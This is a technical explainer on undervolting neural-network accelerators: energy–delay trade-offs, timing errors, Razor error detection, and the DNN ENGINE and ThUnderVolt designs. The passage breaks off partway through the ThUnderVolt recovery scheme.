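# Running neural-network accelerators at voltages where they make errors

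## What does an accelerator gain by accepting errors?

A neural-network accelerator is a chip built to do the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. Its maker sets the supply voltage high enough for every operation to be correct, even on the slowest chip after years in a hot rack. Voltage is also the strongest control over energy, and cutting it by a tenth saves about a fifth of the dynamic energy of each operation. If the voltage falls far enough below the safe level, some results will be wrong, but the network will often give the same answer anyway. Since the second half of the 2010s, a number of chip designers have lowered the voltage on purpose and looked for low-overhead ways to handle the errors.

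Running an accelerator at voltages where it makes errors is a form of approximate computing, which means designing hardware or software to return a result that may be slightly wrong in order to save energy or time. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part I* (Leon, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) traces approximate calculation to the 1960s, when Mitchell used rough logarithms to multiply and divide, but dates the first systematic attempts to define the field to the late 2000s.

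### Planned errors and late signals

Most approximate computing introduces errors that are determined in advance. A designer may store numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, simplify the multiplier circuit, or have a program skip some passes through a loop (loop perforation). One multiplier in the survey, DRUM, uses only the leading bits of its operands. It uses 60% less power and has an average error of 1.47%. It produces the same error every time for the same operands, so an engineer can measure the error once, before the chip is built.

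Undervolting, which many papers call "voltage underscaling" or "over-scaling", means running a circuit below its nominal supply voltage. The circuit's design is exact, but errors appear because some signals arrive too late. Which signals are late depends on the data, the temperature and the individual chip. Leon and colleagues call the resulting errors "timing errors", and use "functional errors" for the mistakes of a simplified circuit.

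The idea of accepting errors is older than these accelerators. In 1999 Rajamohana Hegde and Naresh Shanbhag proposed algorithmic noise tolerance for signal processing, in which a digital filter runs below its safe voltage and a small added circuit estimates the correct output and replaces badly wrong values. A few years later Krishna Palem, then at Georgia Tech, approached the question from physics. He treated a switch as a device that gives the right answer with some probability, and asked how much energy a designer saves by letting that probability drop below one.

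Jie Han and Michael Orshansky later distinguished approximate computing from this probabilistic work because it uses deterministic designs and doesn't assume that the underlying processes are random. Undervolted chips fall between the two. Their circuits are more or less deterministic, but nobody can list the errors beforehand, and researchers mostly model them as random bit flips.

### Voltage, energy and delay

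A digital chip draws dynamic power whenever its signals switch between 0 and 1, because each switch charges or discharges a little capacitance:

P(dynamic) = a × C × V² × f

Here *a* is the activity (the average share of the circuit that switches in a clock cycle), *C* the capacitance, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. The clock signal has an activity of 1, and other signals average about 0.1, according to *Synthesis of signal processing algorithms with constraints on minimal parallelism* (2025). The chip also draws static power, which is the supply voltage times the current that leaks through transistors when nothing switches (*A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs*, 2021). Dynamic power is normally the larger part in compute-heavy work, according to *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026).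 That paper's example is the NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU with a sustained power budget of about 700 W. When such a chip nears its power limit, its controller limits the clock frequency, so an operator can also use an energy saving to run the chip faster.

Dividing the formula by *f* gives the dynamic energy per clock cycle, a × C × V². This energy falls with the square of the voltage, but slowing the clock alone saves no dynamic energy per operation. If r is the underscaling ratio, the supply voltage divided by the nominal voltage, the fraction of dynamic energy saved is 1 − r². That is 19% at r = 0.9 and 57.75% at r = 0.65.

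This last figure appears in *ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018), which simulated an undervolted accelerator down to r = 0.65 and reported savings of up to 57.75%. The exact match suggests that the reported saving comes from applying the square law to the undervolted part of the chip. The paper estimates that this part uses roughly 80% of the chip's power, excluding peripherals, so the saving for the whole chip would be nearer 46%.

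The cost of a lower voltage is speed. A logic gate switches by moving a charge of C × V with a current I, and so needs a time proportional to C × V / I. Sakurai and Newton (1990), in *Alpha-Power Law MOSFET Model and its Applications to CMOS Inverter Delay*, found that the current grows as (V − Vth)^α, where Vth is the threshold voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct. That gives the usual delay law:

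delay ∝ V / (V − Vth)^α

The classical transistor model has α = 2. Sakurai and Newton measured α as 1.2 and 1.5 for the two types of transistor at a gate length of one micrometre, and found that it fell towards 1 as transistors got shorter. A paper on chip ageing, *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025), uses 1.3. The trade-off below is calculated with that exponent, a nominal supply of 0.9 V and an illustrative threshold of 0.3 V.

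| Underscaling ratio r | Dynamic energy saved per operation | Increase in gate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 71% |

Sakurai and Newton warned against using their model close to the threshold voltage, where detailed simulation is needed. In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) simulated an accelerator in a 2-nanometre process. Its highest safe clock speed was 2.1 GHz at the nominal 0.7 V, 1.3 GHz at 0.5 V and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 V.

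Accepting errors lets a designer lower an accelerator's voltage without slowing its clock. A chip can avoid the errors by slowing its clock to match the voltage, as processors routinely do when they have little to do, but on a busy accelerator the lost time can outweigh the energy saved. Once Maras and colleagues allowed for transistors with unusually high thresholds, their array had to run at 1 GHz at 0.5 V, half its normal clock. Their power figures imply that energy per operation fell by about 30%, but the product of energy and delay, a standard measure that counts lost time as well as energy, was 45% worse than at 0.7 V.

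### Critical paths and guardbands

In every clock cycle, data leave one row of flip-flops (one-bit storage elements), pass through a chain of logic gates and arrive at the next row. They must be stable there for a short setup time before the next clock edge and for a moment after it. The slowest chain on the chip, called the critical path, sets the shortest clock period that is always safe. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case in which the clock period is 1.6 nanoseconds and the critical path takes 1.542, leaving a slack of 0.058 nanoseconds, or 3.6% of the period. By the delay law above, a voltage cut of a little under 4% would use up this slack.

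A longer delay on the critical path can cause an error only in cycles when the data switch the gates along that path. According to Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators*, the input pattern determines which paths are active in a given cycle, and the operating conditions determine how slow those paths are. Few paths are long enough to miss the clock edge, and few inputs activate them. Timing speculation relies on this to run a circuit at a higher speed or lower voltage than is guaranteed to be safe, and deals with the errors that result.

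Chip makers do not run so close to the edge. They add a guardband, extra voltage or time that keeps the chip correct under the worst conditions they expect. It covers four things:

- **Process.** Transistors vary from chip to chip and across a single chip.
- **Voltage.** A sudden rise in current makes the supply dip for a moment. Designers raise the nominal voltage to cover the worst such droop, and *ReVolt* (2026) points out that the chip then pays for it under all conditions.
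- **Temperature.** Heat changes how fast transistors switch.
- **Ageing.** Years of electrical stress trap charge in the transistors' insulating layer and raise the threshold voltage. In the example behind the table, a rise of 50 millivolts would slow a gate by 12% at full supply.

Manufacturers generally set one margin for all devices of a type and for the whole guaranteed lifetime, according to *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026). In *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such uniform margins no longer adequate. Li and colleagues show how much speed such margins sacrifice. A conventional analysis, which adds 15% to every delay for ageing and 5% for random variation, allowed a circuit running a convolution (the basic operation of image networks) to clock 4.2% faster than the most conservative method permits. Modelling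 ageing and variation transistor by transistor raised that figure to 12.3%.

So a chip can often run well below its nominal voltage without a single error. *VeSGA* (2026) tested this on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. It lowered the core supply from 0.85 V to 0.65 V, the lowest the regulator allowed. All 7,538 test inputs gave bit-for-bit the same results as before, and the dynamic energy per input halved, somewhat more than the 42% cut the square law predicts. Errors appeared only when the clock also rose, from 187.5 to 214 MHz.

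So part of any reported saving comes from removing the guardband, not from tolerating errors. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the first errors appear near r = 0.9, so about 19 of the 58 percentage points saved at r = 0.65 come before any error and 39 after. Even the first 19 carry some risk, because the guardband protects the chip when it is old or hot. Maras and colleagues separate these savings unusually clearly. Their design blocks the unreliable bits and retrains the network to do without them. On two image networks, it saved 41% and 43% of the energy relative to nominal voltage, but only 18% and 20% relative to the same array at the same low voltage with a clock slow enough to avoid errors. The rest of the benefit is speed.

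### Inside the array

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Each output is the sum of a neuron's inputs, each multiplied by its weight. A circuit called a multiply-and-accumulate (MAC) unit performs one step of this calculation by multiplying one weight by one input and adding the product to a running total, the partial sum.

A systolic array is a grid of MAC units that pass data only to their neighbours. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the model for ThUnderVolt and many later studies, has a 256 × 256 grid of 65,536 units. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, each unit first loads one weight and keeps it. Inputs then enter from the left, one per row in each cycle, with each row starting a cycle later than the row above. Each input moves right and is multiplied by a new weight at every step, while partial sums move down. At the bottom of a column,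 the partial sum includes 256 products and is a finished output. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in 256 columns, which saves a great deal of memory energy. Multiplying a batch of 256 inputs by a 256 × 256 weight matrix takes 768 cycles and almost 17 million MAC operations.

Weights and inputs usually have 8 bits, but the sums of their products need many more. With inputs from 0 to 255 and weights down to −128, a single product can reach 32,640 in size, and a sum of 256 products can reach 8,355,840. That just fits in a signed 24-bit number, whose limit is 8,388,607. Zhang and colleagues use 24-bit partial sums, as do Maras and colleagues, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues use 32 bits, which leaves room for longer sums. Ordinary results are far from these limits, so the top bits of the partial sum carry almost no information most of the time.

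### Why late signals damage the high bits

A neuron with inputs 10, 20 and 6 and weights −2, 3 and 5 adds the products −20, 60 and 30, so its partial sum goes from −20 to 40 to 70. In binary, 70 is 0100 0110, with zeros in all the higher positions. An error that flips the bit worth 2 changes the result to 68, while one that flips the bit worth 2²⁰ changes it to 1,048,646.

The difference grows when the accelerator scales each sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. If it divides by 16, both 70 and 68 round to 4, which removes the small error. The sum with the large error comes out as 127, the highest value a signed 8-bit number can hold.

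Timing errors tend to be the damaging kind because carries in addition travel from the low bits to the high bits. The second step, −20 + 60, is an example. Computers write a negative number with ones in all its upper positions, so −20 is a long run of ones that ends in 1110 1100. Adding 60 creates a carry in the third position, which has to turn the upper ones into zeros, one position after another, up to the 24th. Suppose the voltage is so low that the clock edge comes when the carry has passed through only the lowest 16 positions. Those bits are correct, but the upper eight are still ones, so the unit stores −65,496 instead of 40. After the last product, the neuron's output is −65,466 instead of 70. Commercial adders use shortcuts that speed up the carry, but their high bits still tend to settle last.

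Simulations are consistent with this. Maras and colleagues found errors almost only in the top 7 of 24 bits, though with strong variation in threshold voltage they began at about the 12th bit. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors were more common in the high bits of a simulated 22-nanometre array. In one layer of a small digit-recognition network at r = 0.85, Zhang and colleagues counted errors in 0.01% of MAC operations, but the typical error (the root mean square) was 33.9 times the average correct value. These simulations don't establish whether fabricated chips fail in the same way.

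Maras and colleagues also found that 4-bit inputs are no safer than 8-bit ones, because the glitches arise in the 24-bit adder whatever the input precision. But low precision keeps the true result small, so a designer can discard the unreliable upper bits without losing anything.

The order of the additions also affects the timing error rate, though it doesn't change the final sum. If the neuron above handles its positive weights first, the partial sum goes 60, 90, 70 and never changes sign. Li and colleagues report that reordering a network's weights along these lines cut the timing error rate by a factor of 4.9 on average, and by a factor of 7.8 when they also grouped similar outputs together.

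That result is somewhat at odds with the argument by Maras and colleagues that systolic arrays are so regular that the worst-case path is in constant use and a slow carry chain fails persistently. Part of the disagreement is probably due to how far past the safe limit the arrays run. An array that runs at 2 GHz when its safe limit is 1.3 GHz is much further past its limit than one at r = 0.85, and many more of its paths will be late.

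### Errors in stored values

Low voltage also corrupts SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that holds weights and intermediate values, but by another mechanism. An SRAM cell stores its bit in two transistor circuits that hold each other's state. Lowering the voltage shrinks the cell's noise margin, the largest disturbance it can withstand, until the weakest cells lose their bits. Storage involves no carry chain, so a weight's highest bit is as exposed as its lowest. A flipped bit in a weight corrupts every calculation that uses the weight until the chip reloads it, whereas a late sum corrupts only one result. Slowing the clock gives late logic time to finish, but it cannot restore a lost bit.

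An error-correcting code can protect memory with only a few extra bits per word, enough to locate and repair a single flipped bit. According to *VolTune* (2026), the built-in code could correct over 90% of the faults in experiments on undervolted FPGA memories. No equally simple code covers a sum that a MAC unit is still computing, so designers turned to special storage elements, such as the Razor flip-flop, to catch late signals.

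A wrong control signal can corrupt the whole computation, which a neural network cannot tolerate, so many designs undervolt only the arithmetic. *GAVINA* (2025) gives the arithmetic array its own supply and keeps the memories and control logic at voltages where they make no errors.

### Why a network can absorb a small error

One wrong bit may crash a machine running an ordinary program, but in a neural network it usually shifts a number only a little, as Xie and colleagues note in their ageing study. Several features of the computation then reduce the error's effect. Each output sums hundreds of products, most of them small because trained weights cluster near zero. Scaling the sum back to 8 bits rounds away errors in its lowest bits. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero, which removes any error that leaves the sum negative. Finally, a classifier only needs the right answer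 to score higher than the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their image network, with 1,000 possible answers, tolerated fewer errors than their speech network, with 183, because the scores of its top two answers tend to be closer.

All of these depend on the error being small, and timing errors often are not. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when as few as 0.1% of MAC operations went wrong without mitigation. By contrast, the system in *VeSGA* represents data as long strings of bits and decides by majority vote, so every bit counts equally. When *VeSGA* flipped one bit in ten at random, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

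## How does a chip detect a timing error and recover from it?

In 2003 a group at the University of Michigan and the chip designer ARM proposed Razor, a circuit that samples a signal twice, compares the samples and triggers a repair when they differ. They designed it for ordinary processors, where one wrong result can crash a program, so the chip must correct every error. The first neural-network chips built on Razor kept the detection but dropped the exact correction.

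Razor checks the critical paths themselves, whereas earlier processors that adjusted their own voltage often relied on a delay chain, a string of gates slightly slower than the critical path. A controller lowered the voltage until a signal only just reached the end of the chain in time. The chain couldn't reflect a hot spot or a voltage dip elsewhere on the chip, so designers still had to add a margin, as Ernst, Das and colleagues explained in *IEEE Micro* in 2004.

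### Sampling the same signal twice

A Razor flip-flop consists of an ordinary flip-flop and a shadow latch, a second storage element that samples the same input a little later. *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction* (Das, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) described the first complete processor to use Razor flip-flops. At 140 MHz, the processor's clock cycle lasted 7.1 nanoseconds, and the shadow latch sampled the input 3 nanoseconds after the main flip-flop.

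Suppose a lowered voltage makes a signal take 8 nanoseconds to arrive. The main flip-flop samples at 7.1 nanoseconds, so it stores the old value and passes it on. The shadow latch samples at 10.1 nanoseconds, so it holds the right value. A comparator detects the difference and raises an error signal.

By then the next stage of the processor has already started on the wrong value. The chip cancels that work, copies the shadow latch's value into the main flip-flop and runs the next stage again. The late stage doesn't have to repeat its work, because its correct result is already in the shadow latch. So a program always makes progress, even if every instruction is late.

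Ernst and colleagues compared three ways to organise this recovery:

- **Stopping the clock.** The whole processor waits for one cycle while the correct values go in. If every stage made an error in every cycle, the processor would still run at half speed. The difficulty is that the error signal has to reach the whole chip within one cycle.
- **Flushing backwards.** The error signal travels back one stage at a time and discards the instructions behind the late one, which then start again. This takes several cycles but needs no chip-wide signal. The 2006 processor used this method.
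- **Rolling back.** Each register keeps a short queue of its earlier values, so the processor can step back a few cycles. Each entry in the queue raises the energy of the register's flip-flop by about 15%.

Repeating work after an error is called replay. It works only if no unchecked result reaches permanent storage, so Das and colleagues added a stage that holds results before the processor writes them.

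### Short paths and undecided signals

The late sample can pick up data from the next calculation, which starts at the clock edge that ends the current one. If that data travels along a short path, it can arrive within the 3 nanoseconds and overwrite the shadow latch before it closes. The comparator would then report an error that never happened, and the recovery would replace a correct value with a wrong one.

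Every path into a Razor flip-flop must therefore take longer than the sampling delay, so designers add buffers to slow down the fast ones. The 2006 chip needed 2,388 buffers for its 207 Razor flip-flops, which made up 7.4% of all its flip-flops because only paths that might be late need checking. In simulation, the buffers used 2.6% of the chip's power and the Razor flip-flops used 0.31%.

A longer sampling delay requires more buffers, but with a shorter one the voltage can't be lowered as far. The shadow latch must hold the right value even in the worst conditions, because nothing checks it. If a signal arrives too late for both samples, both may hold the same wrong value and the error goes undetected.

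The other difficulty is metastability. When a signal changes almost exactly at the clock edge, the flip-flop's output can hover between 0 and 1 for a while, and one circuit may read it as 0 while another reads it as 1. Das and colleagues added a detector made of two inverters that switch at different voltages. If the output is between those voltages, the inverters give different results, and the chip treats this as an ordinary timing error.

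The combined error signal can itself become metastable, though Das and colleagues calculated the probability as less than 2 × 10⁻³⁰. As a last resort the chip would flush everything, rerun the instruction and raise the voltage, but this never happened in four months of testing.

### A controller that looks for errors

Once a chip can count its errors, it can set its own voltage. A controller raises the voltage when the error rate is above a target and lowers it when the rate is below. Zero errors would be a poor target, because the controller couldn't tell from a count of zero how much further it could lower the voltage.

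Das and colleagues set their controller to target errors in 0.1% of clock cycles. It adjusted the voltage once per millisecond, in steps of 2.15 millivolts. On a program that alternated between instructions with short and long paths, the voltage settled at an average of 1.59 V in the short-path phases and 1.72 V in the long-path phases, so the safe voltage depended on what the program was doing.

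The controller was also slow. When a hard phase began, the error rate jumped to about 15% and stayed above the target until the voltage rose enough. At 2.15 millivolts per millisecond, a rise of 130 millivolts takes about 60 milliseconds. Razor corrected every error during the delay, so the program lost some speed but no accuracy. A chip that doesn't correct its errors could lose accuracy during such a delay. Ernst and colleagues found in simulation that more elaborate controllers gained little.

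### Why energy has a minimum

Lowering the voltage saves energy on every operation, but each recovery costs some. If one recovery uses as much energy as *c* ordinary cycles, and errors occur in a fraction *p* of cycles, the energy for a given piece of work is roughly:

E ∝ V² × (1 + c × p)

The first factor falls slowly as the voltage drops, while *p* rises very fast. On the 2006 chips, the error rate was about one in 100 million cycles at the point of first failure, the highest voltage at which any error appeared. About 120 millivolts lower it was one in 1,000, a tenfold increase for every 24 millivolts. Ernst and colleagues had measured nearly the same rate of increase on a multiplier inside an FPGA. Its errors rose from one in 1.8 billion multiplications at 1.52 V to one in 20 at 1.34 V, or tenfold for every 23 millivolts.

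At around 1.5 V, cutting the voltage by 24 millivolts saves about 3% of the energy. Suppose each recovery uses as much energy as 10 cycles. A cut that raises the error rate from 0.01% to 0.1% then adds about 1% in recovery energy, which is less than the 3% it saves. The next 24-millivolt cut also saves 3%, but it raises the error rate to 1% and adds another 9% in recovery energy, so the total rises. Das and colleagues measured the minimum energy at an error rate of about 0.1%.

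This is why a chip that corrects every error can run only modestly below the point of first failure. If a design could leave errors uncorrected, *c* would be zero, and energy would keep falling as the voltage dropped, until the results became too poor to use.

### The original savings

Das and colleagues measured 33 chips in a 0.18-micrometre process, which is very old by current standards, and reported an average energy saving of 50% at 120 MHz. The reference was the voltage that all 33 chips would have needed without Razor. The slowest chip made its first errors at 1.76 V at room temperature. Das and colleagues added 0.10 V for operation at 105 °C and 0.18 V for supply droops, which gave 2.04 V. They published a detailed breakdown for two of the chips:

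| Operating point at 120 MHz | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case voltage (2.04 V) | 160.5 mW | 162.8 mW |
| Point of first failure (1.63 V and 1.74 V) | 104.5 mW | 119.4 mW |
| Errors in 0.1% of cycles | 89.7 mW | 99.6 mW |
| Total saving | 44% | 39% |

Most of this saving came from removing the guardband. Going below the point of first failure saved a further 14% on chip 1 and 17% on chip 2, and between 5% and 23% across all the chips. The savings also depend heavily on the reference voltage. Compared with the 130 mW the processor used at the process's nominal 1.8 V, the two chips saved about 31% and 23%, although a slow chip would not have been safe at 1.8 V when hot. The figures exclude the energy lost in the external voltage regulator.

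An earlier simulation by Ernst and colleagues gave savings of 25% to 35%, depending on the program. They also simulated a processor with a separate supply for each pipeline stage, so that the slowest stage no longer set the voltage for the others. This saved 38%, nearly twice as much as one shared supply saved in the same comparison, but putting several independent supplies on one chip is difficult and expensive.

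### DNN ENGINE: detection without replay

Researchers at Harvard and Arm applied Razor to neural networks in DNN ENGINE, a 28-nanometre chip for small battery-powered devices. They presented it in 2017, and *DNN Engine* (Whatmough, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes it in full. The accelerator has eight MAC units that work in parallel, each on a different neuron, and 1 MB of on-chip memory for the weights. It runs fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

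The chip has Razor flip-flops in two places, where weights arrive from memory and where the MAC units store their running totals. Minerva, an earlier Harvard design, had already applied Razor to weight memory. The Razor flip-flops make up less than 11% of the chip's flip-flops. All other paths, including those that control the computation, have 30% spare time. The chip never replays an operation. It uses Razor to count late signals and several other techniques to make them harmless.

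Storing the weights as **sign-magnitude numbers** makes late bits less harmful. A late bit keeps its old value, so it does harm only if it was supposed to change. In the usual format, two's complement, −1 is 11111111 and +1 is 00000001, so seven of the eight bits differ. Trained weights are mostly small and have random signs, so the high bits keep flipping from one weight to the next. Sign-magnitude stores the sign in one bit and the size in the others, so −1 becomes 10000001 and differs from +1 only in the sign bit. The other high bits mostly stay at zero. The number of late words at a given voltage was almost the same in both formats, but the late bits did less damage with sign-magnitude.

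The chip can also zero any bit that Razor flags as late. In sign-magnitude, this can only shrink a weight's magnitude or make the weight positive. In two's complement, it can turn a small weight into a large one. For example, clearing the second-highest bit of an 8-bit −1 gives −65.

**Time borrowing** protects the running totals. A wrong bit in a total stays there through all the additions that follow, and the chip cannot simply set it to zero. So Whatmough and colleagues replaced the flip-flop that holds the total with a latch that stays open for 90 to 300 picoseconds after the clock edge, which lets a late value through. An ordinary flip-flop beside it samples at the edge, and if the two differ, the chip counts a timing violation. This reverses the original Razor design, which passed on the on-time sample and used the late one as the check.

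Normally a late start would make the next step late as well. A MAC unit avoids this because the adder's two inputs, the product and the running total, arrive at different times. Suppose a multiplication takes 700 picoseconds and an addition 400, in a 1,000-picosecond clock cycle. The new total is ready 100 picoseconds after the clock edge, and the open latch captures it. The next addition can't begin until the next product is ready, 700 picoseconds into the cycle. The total has arrived by then, so the delay doesn't build up.

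The MAC units also use sign-magnitude numbers and keep separate totals for positive and negative products. With the products −20, 60 and 30 from the earlier example, the totals would be 90 and 20, and the units would subtract only at the end. Neither total changes sign, which avoids the long carry that turned 40 into −65,496.

### What the chip tolerated

Whatmough and colleagues tested the chip on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They kept the clock at 1 GHz, lowered the voltage, and recorded the highest rate of timing violations at which the chip still classified 98.36% of the digits correctly, at most 0.14 percentage points below its best result.

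With sign-magnitude numbers and masking of late bits, the chip could tolerate more than one in ten weight reads being late. The reported tolerance for the MAC units was on a similar scale, mostly because of time borrowing, and the rate for both together was again above one in ten. According to the conference slides, *A 28nm SoC with a 1.2GHz 568nJ/Prediction Sparse Deep-Neural-Network Engine* (2017), the combined measures raised the tolerable rate by a factor of more than a million, so without them the chip could tolerate fewer than one late word in a million.

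The "one in ten" figure counts signals that arrived late, and many of those never became wrong values, because the latch caught them or the bit had not changed. So it doesn't contradict the finding by Zhang and colleagues that getting 0.1% of MAC operations wrong is already harmful. If anything, the result for the unprotected chip suggests that the network had little tolerance of its own for errors in the high bits.

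At its rated speed of 667 MHz, the chip would normally need 0.9 V. The first timing violations appeared at 0.77 V, where power was 30% lower than at 0.9 V, and accuracy began to fall below 0.715 V, where power was 40% lower. Tolerating errors therefore accounts for 10 of the 40 percentage points saved, or about 14% of the power used at 0.77 V. This is very close to the saving Razor achieved on processors with full correction. Tolerating errors made the chip simpler, since it needed no replay circuits, but did not by itself save much more power than correcting them.

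At 0.715 V the chip used 0.36 microjoules per prediction. At the full 0.9 V it could run at 1.2 GHz, using 0.57 microjoules. Both settings are at the limit, with no margin for a sudden dip in the supply voltage. Whatmough and colleagues suggested that a product should run somewhere between the first timing violation and the limit, with a controller that aims for a small error rate. All the optimisations together cut energy per prediction by a factor of more than nine. Lower voltage was not the main contributor, and skipping neurons whose output was zero or close to it accounted for a factor of 3.7.

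### The 16-nanometre successor

The next chip, described in *A 16-nm Always-On DNN Processor* (Lee, Whatmough and colleagues, 2019), addressed the problem of sudden voltage dips. It kept the eight MAC units and the 1 MB of weight memory. The chip runs at any supply from 0.4 V to 1 V, and its Razor counters find the right combination of voltage and clock speed without factory calibration. *A Wide Dynamic Range Sparse FC-DNN Processor with Multi-Cycle Banked SRAM Read* (2018), a shorter paper on the same chip by the same group, describes how the logic and the weight memory have separate supplies, each adjusted to follow its own very small error rate.

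This kind of controller is far too slow to respond to a droop. On this chip, the supply voltage oscillated at about 68 MHz after a sudden change in current, so each cycle lasted roughly 15 nanoseconds. Lee and colleagues warned that a droop could cause a burst of errors too large for the network to tolerate, and might also corrupt the control logic.

Lee and colleagues used the Razor error signal to slow the clock directly. When any latch detects a late signal, the clock generator runs 10% slower within three cycles and stays slow for a set number of cycles. Until the slower clock takes effect, time borrowing keeps the first late signals from causing errors. Most designs first pass the error signal through extra flip-flops to remove metastability, which would have added two cycles to the response. Lee and colleagues avoided this delay by designing the clock generator so that a metastable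 signal can't cause a false clock pulse.

The scheme was tested with an on-chip circuit that causes voltage droops by briefly shorting the supply. Without the adaptive clock, accuracy on MNIST collapsed once the droop exceeded 4% of the supply voltage. With it, the chip tolerated droops of about 10% with almost no loss of accuracy. The chip could therefore run at a lower voltage in normal operation, which saved 8.4% of the energy.

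The chip's best result was 151 nanojoules per MNIST prediction at 98.51% accuracy, 2.3 times less energy than its predecessor used. Razor accounts for only part of the improvement. A newer manufacturing process, a very low clock speed and a change to the memory also contributed. The memory change gave each weight read two cycles instead of one, which avoids late reads. With the logic at 1 V, the memory could then run at 0.68 V without losing speed, and total power fell from 135 to 93 mW. The reported operating points were at the point where errors first appeared, so this chip relied less on the network's tolerance of errors than DNN ENGINE did at its limit.

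Both sets of results were measured on fabricated chips, unlike most later results on undervolted accelerators, but the chips were small and the tasks easy. Whatmough and colleagues noted that a network can handle MNIST with one-bit weights. Lee and colleagues also ran keyword spotting, face matching and activity recognition, but tested the effect of droops on accuracy only with MNIST. Eight MAC units are also far fewer than the 65,536 in Google's TPU, where some unit would be late in almost every cycle, so a chip that relied on replay would make little progress.

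## Why does re-execution fail on large arrays, and how does ThUnderVolt avoid it?

Replay is cheap on a processor because late signals are rare. How rare they are on a large array depends on the number of MAC units. If each unit makes a timing error with probability *p* per cycle, it is on time with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N units are on time with probability (1 − p)^N. The global error rate, the share of cycles in which at least one unit is late, is therefore:

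global error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Zhang and colleagues considered an array the size of Google's TPU, with 65,536 units. If each unit makes one error in 100,000 cycles, the probability that a cycle has no errors, (1 − p)^N, is about 0.52, so about 48% of cycles contain an error.

| Error rate per unit | 8 units (DNN ENGINE) | 1,024 units (32 × 32 array) | 65,536 units (TPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 6% |
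| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The original Razor processors used the least energy when errors occurred in about 0.1% of cycles. To keep the whole TPU-sized array at that rate, each unit could make only one error in 65 million cycles. The Razor chips made one error in 100 million cycles at the point of first failure, and errors became ten times as common with every 24 millivolts below it. A MAC unit with the same failure curve could run only about 4 millivolts below the point of first failure, compared with about 120 for a processor.

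### One late unit stops the whole array

The units can't recover separately, because a systolic array relies on exact timing. In each cycle, the unit in row 5 of a column receives a partial sum from row 4 and an input from the left, both for the same image. If the unit in row 4 repeats its step, the sum for image 7 arrives one cycle late, together with the input for image 8. Row 5 then adds a product for image 8 to the sum for image 7. *Efficient Hardware for Deep Learning*, a web page by EnSuRe, the New York University group that designed ThUnderVolt, gives this loss of synchrony as the reason ordinary re-execution doesn't work on systolic arrays.

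When one unit repeats a step, all the others must wait. A chip could stop the clock of the whole array for one cycle, but the error signal would have to reach all 65,536 units within that cycle, which is impractical. Alternatively, the units can pass the signal from neighbour to neighbour. A stall signal then travels left and up from the unit repeating the step, while an empty step travels right and down. When the stall signal reaches the left edge, all 256 rows of inputs skip a cycle. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this method performs no better than stopping the clock.

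They estimated that even an ideal recovery, which takes a single cycle, would save at most 20% of the array's energy. The energy formula for Razor, V² × (1 + c × p), gives a similar limit if *p* is the global error rate and a lost cycle uses as much energy as a working one (c = 1). At 0.9 of nominal voltage (r = 0.9), errors are only beginning to appear, and the energy is 0.9², or 81% of nominal. At lower voltages nearly every cycle soon contains an error, so the work takes twice as long and the energy is 2 × r². That is 128% of nominal at r = 0.8 and 85% at r = 0.65, which is still more than at r = 0.9. If each recovery took five cycles, the energy at r = 0.65 would be about 2.5 times nominal.

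### What happens if the errors pass through

Ignoring timing errors and relying on the network's tolerance adds the least overhead. Zhang and colleagues also tried this, and at r = 0.85, an error rate of 0.01% produced a root-mean-square error of 33.9 times the average correct value.

A few outputs with very large errors would explain both numbers. Each output in that layer is a sum of 256 products, so with one error in 10,000 operations, about 2.5% of the outputs contain an error. For the root-mean-square error to reach 33.9 times the average, each of those outputs must be off by about 210 times the average. (This ignores wrong values arriving from earlier layers.) In a layer of 256 neurons, about six would have huge errors for every image, and the next layer would add those values into its own sums.

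In all four networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, accuracy fell sharply once the voltage dropped below r = 0.9, where errors begin. Ignoring errors therefore yields roughly the same 20% saving as ideal replay. Maras and colleagues found even more severe damage in their 2-nanometre design. When they injected errors sampled from a gate-level simulation into ResNet-50, a widely used image network, accuracy fell to 0% even with only one faulty MAC unit in the array.

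### Finishing late and dropping the next product

ThUnderVolt detects timing errors as Razor does but recovers from them with a different method, TE-Drop. When a MAC unit finishes late, its correct sum becomes available during the next cycle. TE-Drop sends that sum to the next unit down the column, which passes it on without adding its own product. The column omits one product but doesn't stall, and the other columns are unaffected.

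The extra circuit in each unit is small. A multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two inputs, picks either the unit's own new sum or the corrected sum from the unit above. With a clock cycle of 1,000 picoseconds, a recovery would go as follows:

1. At 0 picoseconds, the clock edge arrives. The sum isn't ready, so the main flip-flops store a wrong value.
2. At 500 picoseconds, the shadow flip-flops sample the same signal. By now the sum is correct.
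3. By about 667 picoseconds, the comparators and an OR gate have combined the results for all protected bits into one error signal.
4. By about 687 picoseconds, the next unit's multiplexer has switched to the corrected sum. About 310 picoseconds remain before the next clock edge.

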